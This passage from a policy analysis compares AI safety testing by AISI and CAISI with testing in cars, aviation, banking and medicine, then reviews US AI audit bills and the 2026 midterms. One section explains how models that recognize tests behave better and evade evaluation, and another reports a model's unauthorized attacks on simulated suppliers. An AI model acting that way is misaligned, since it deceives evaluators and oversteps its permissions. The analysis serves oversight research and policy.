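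Release schedules are a bigger obstacle, because a law can't easily slow the technology down. An EPA certificate covers a model year, and in 2002 the FDA's goal for a standard drug review was ten months. Google recently released four models in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days. A government could require AI developers to wait, as it does with drug makers, but it would then have to decide whether each small update needs a new test. NIST already faces this question with encryption software.

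Testers also need to know what counts as failing. Emissions testers can check a car against a set limit. AI testers can tell whether a model found the flag in a hacking exercise or whether a safeguard failed, but governments haven't agreed on how dangerous a model's abilities must be to stop its release. Stein and colleagues counted 338 published international standards for aviation, with 28 more in draft, whereas a European committee was still discussing 12 requests for AI standards. Tests can still be useful without a pass mark. A CBEST test of a bank, for example, ends in a plan for repairs, and AISI's rounds of jailbreaking and fixing work in much the same way.

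The state can compete for some specialists more easily than for others. In Stein and colleagues' data, a cybersecurity analyst in the nuclear industry earned $122,000, well below the $195,200 maximum on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. Leading AI researchers can earn millions. Still, the problem isn't hopeless. AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff, and the FDA and the military's red teams built useful programs while losing people to industry.

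Tests become outdated much faster in AI than in car testing. The EPA has used standard driving patterns for more than 50 years, while new AI models have already solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest practice network.

Getting companies to pay should be the easiest condition to meet, if legislators want it. The Institute for Progress's equipped version of CAISSI would cost up to $84 million a year. Divided among 24 frontier models, that is $3.5 million each, which the largest developers could easily afford. But very few companies would pay. Stein and colleagues assume a market of six firms, two of which hold a quarter each. If fees followed market share, either of those two could cut the testing body's income by 25 percent by leaving a voluntary scheme. If carmakers pay for similar numbers of certificates, none provides close to that share of the EPA's budget, and carmakers can't opt out.

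The table summarizes how far each sector meets the conditions. The ratings are judgments based on the case histories, and sectors rated "partly" can have very different problems.

| Sector | Power to demand the product | Slow product cycles | Agreed standard of failure | Affordable staff | Lasting tests | Companies pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (EPA) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
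| Nuclear plants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Airports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Banks (CBEST) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Medicines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| AI (AISI and CAISSI) | No | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly no | No |

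Every other sector has a "yes" in the first column, as the EU AI Office would. But staff shortages are common, and several regulators have coped by making companies supply or pay for testers. This worked tolerably when the government kept control of the scenarios and the verdict, as in the mock assaults on nuclear plants. It worked badly with the 737 MAX, when too few officials understood what they were delegating.

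CBEST probably carries over best. Its attackers choose their own methods, the company being tested pays for them, and it doesn't need a pass mark. But a CBEST attack takes about 14 weeks, and an AI developer's systems can change much more in that time than a bank's. An AI version would have to test a developer's systems continuously, or test a few important models and accept that others are released without this testing. The EPA's practice of retesting a sample also carries over, provided that the tests are unpredictable. The FDA's fees carry over only if governments first require approval.

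### What makes AI easier to test

AI testers have some advantages over car and aircraft regulators. A crash test destroys the car, and an emissions test occupies a set of rollers for half an hour, but a practice network is software, so AISI can copy it and run a hundred attempts at once. Every copy of a model's weights is also identical. The EPA has to check that production cars match the prototype, while an AI tester mainly has to check that the developer sent the right version with the right safeguards.

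Countries can also share the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, and that several national institutes already use its free testing tool, Inspect. If eleven institutes each built one hard practice network and shared it, each would have eleven while paying to build only one. A poorer country could run good tests without employing the people who designed them. The EPA could not share its work this way, because another country would have needed its own laboratory to use the same driving test.

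Stein and colleagues warn that sharing tests could let them leak into the data that developers use to train new models, after which a high score might mean only that the model had seen the answers. The chance of a leak grows as more institutes hold copies. A fault in a shared test would also mislead every country that used it at once, and governments won't share tests that reveal secret intelligence. Inspect avoids most of these problems because it is software for running tests and doesn't contain the secret ones.

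### Models that recognize tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but a language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because it reads everything the tester gives it and test scenarios often look artificial. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the test is misleading.

The size of the error depends on how often this happens. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *q* of ordinary runs and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a fraction *r* of tests, testers will measure a rate of

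*q* × (1 − *r*)

In one experiment, AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol recognized 9 percent of tests. If a model never misbehaves in tests it recognizes, a true misbehavior rate of 1 percent would look like 0.91 percent at that level of recognition, a trivial difference. If a later model recognized 90 percent of tests, the same rate would look like 0.1 percent, and testers would need about ten times as many runs to see the same number of incidents.

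The formula may be too optimistic. It assumes that a model is equally likely to recognize any test, but scenarios meant to elicit extremely harmful behavior may be the easiest to recognize. Testers can also count only the cases that leave a trace, such as a remark in the model's written reasoning, so they would miss a model that recognized a test without mentioning it.

AI testers can copy the EPA's response to Volkswagen by making scenarios more realistic and changing them often. The closest equivalent to measuring emissions on the road is studying how people use a model and how it responds. Stein and colleagues suggest giving auditors anonymized usage data for some kinds of evaluation. Developers hold those data, so this remedy again depends on access.

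Reliance on consent also gives a tester a reason to soften its criticism of a developer's current model, because it needs the developer's goodwill to see the next one. The EPA did not depend on Volkswagen's goodwill to get cars to test. The pressure on AISI evidently isn't overwhelming, since it has published unflattering results, including GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized attacks on simulated suppliers.

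### Licensed auditors in the draft Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would create a market of private auditors and put CAISSI in charge of it. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* explains how the system would work:

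1. CAISSI licenses private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations.
2. Each developer with more than $500 million in revenue publishes a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hires a licensed auditor.
3. The developer gives the auditor enough access to check whether it follows the plan and whether the plan is good enough.
4. The auditor reports to CAISSI, which can revoke its license if it loses its independence or uses obsolete methods.

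The draft would authorize $100 million a year and higher pay for experts, and would let CAISSI charge fees to auditors and large developers. It addresses three of the missing conditions: access, affordable staff and payment by companies. According to an excerpt from Roll Call's report, CAISSI's powers would end after three years. That would make it harder to recruit people with secure jobs elsewhere.

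In a paper from U.S. Representative Lori Trahan (2026), the sponsors argue that private auditors are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same technology as the developers. Private firms can also pay more and hire faster. The draft avoids a queue for government approval too. As American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains, developers would have to disclose their risks and undergo audits but wouldn't need permission to release a model.

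The weak point is that the developer chooses its auditor. Stein and colleagues expect such auditors to be lenient so that the company hires them again. They would accept the arrangement only for well-understood risks with standard tests, and catastrophic risks from AI are poorly understood and hard to test in a standard way. Private auditors are better suited to checking whether a company follows its own plan than to judging how much a model could help a bioterrorist. CBEST limits the same conflict of interest by having the regulator approve the scope and read drafts, and the act would need something similar.

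According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, audits would take place twice a year. At Google's recent pace, a developer would release about 15 models between audits, so auditors could examine its procedures but not every model. The draft would also protect auditors from liability for losses caused by models they had audited. Without that protection, few firms might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but the protection also gives auditors less reason to be careful. Transformer adds that developers wouldn't have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

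If six developers each had two audits a year, CAISSI would receive 12 reports, far fewer than NIST's encryption reviewers handle. It could read them closely and repeat some of the tests, provided it kept enough people who run tests themselves.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats' commission on AI also found it inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The most damaging dispute had little to do with testing and concerned the draft's three-year override of state laws aimed at the development of AI models. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the override a "non-starter" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Most Democrats thought it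 was too broad, Transformer reported, and it all but ended the full draft's chances in the current Congress.

The sponsors then split up the draft. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) describes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger one. Its requirements would vary with the developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). A large developer can afford audits and may prefer one national rule to many state ones, so OpenAI's support doesn't show that the audits would be strict.

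Writing from a financial auditing perspective, Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records that companies make at the time of their decisions. The 737 MAX case supports the point about records. Investigators could reconstruct Boeing's decisions years later because the company had kept minutes and test results, but the FAA hadn't seen the important ones in time.

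### The AI Security and Innovation Act

A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would make CAISI permanent and write its duties into law, but otherwise leave it much as it is. A House committee approved the $20 million bill in June. Some lawmakers wanted more money, but Transformer reports that a procedural rule blocked their amendments because a bill can't exceed the ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

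Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISSI do "a little bit better, and a little bit more" of its current work. Legal status would also make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the center, and might reassure prospective staff. The bill wouldn't require developers to provide models. Of the six conditions, it would slightly improve staffing and leave the others unchanged.

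The bill also orders a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose main task is to promote economic growth, and that could conflict with delaying a profitable model. The Energy Department also has secure computers and nuclear expertise. But a move would take up managers' time, and a center with about 30 people doesn't have much to spare.

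### The proposed clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' memo, published on 28 September 2026, addresses a conflict of interest that the Great American AI Act leaves unresolved. It proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. A company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. The fees would also give new auditing firms a steadier income, which could increase the small supply of testers over time.

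Assigning auditors is the best part of the plan. Private auditors do poor work when their interests are tied to the client's, according to auditing research reviewed by Stein and colleagues.

The scheme's weak point is that membership is voluntary. The developers most worried about the results could stay out, and those that joined could threaten to leave and stop paying fees. Congress could make membership compulsory, but the scheme would then face the same political fight as the bills. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which is why it relies on private auditors under public oversight. But a federal clearinghouse would face some of the same pressure, because White House officials who influence CAISI could also try to influence which auditors get accredited.

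### After the November elections

None of these plans had become law by the elections. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That week a bipartisan group asked House leaders to act immediately (U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The clearinghouse is only proposed in a policy memo, so someone would first have to turn it into a bill.

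Democrats won both houses in November, with 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. This would give CAISSI, or whichever body did the work, the power that every other regulator in the table already has. It would also make the staff shortage far more serious. If a team of about 30 had to approve every frontier model, developers would either wait in a queue, as makers of encryption products do, or press the government to delegate.

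Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump could veto any such law. An override would need two-thirds of each house, so at least 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate would have to join every Democrat. Hashim thinks the defeat might make the president more willing to sign. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues instead that the threat of a veto gives Congress a reason to write light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. On that view, the AI Security and Innovation Act has better prospects than compulsory approval.

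Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask what evaluations CAISI now does and how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence. They could also ask how many days and people CAISI had to evaluate each model.
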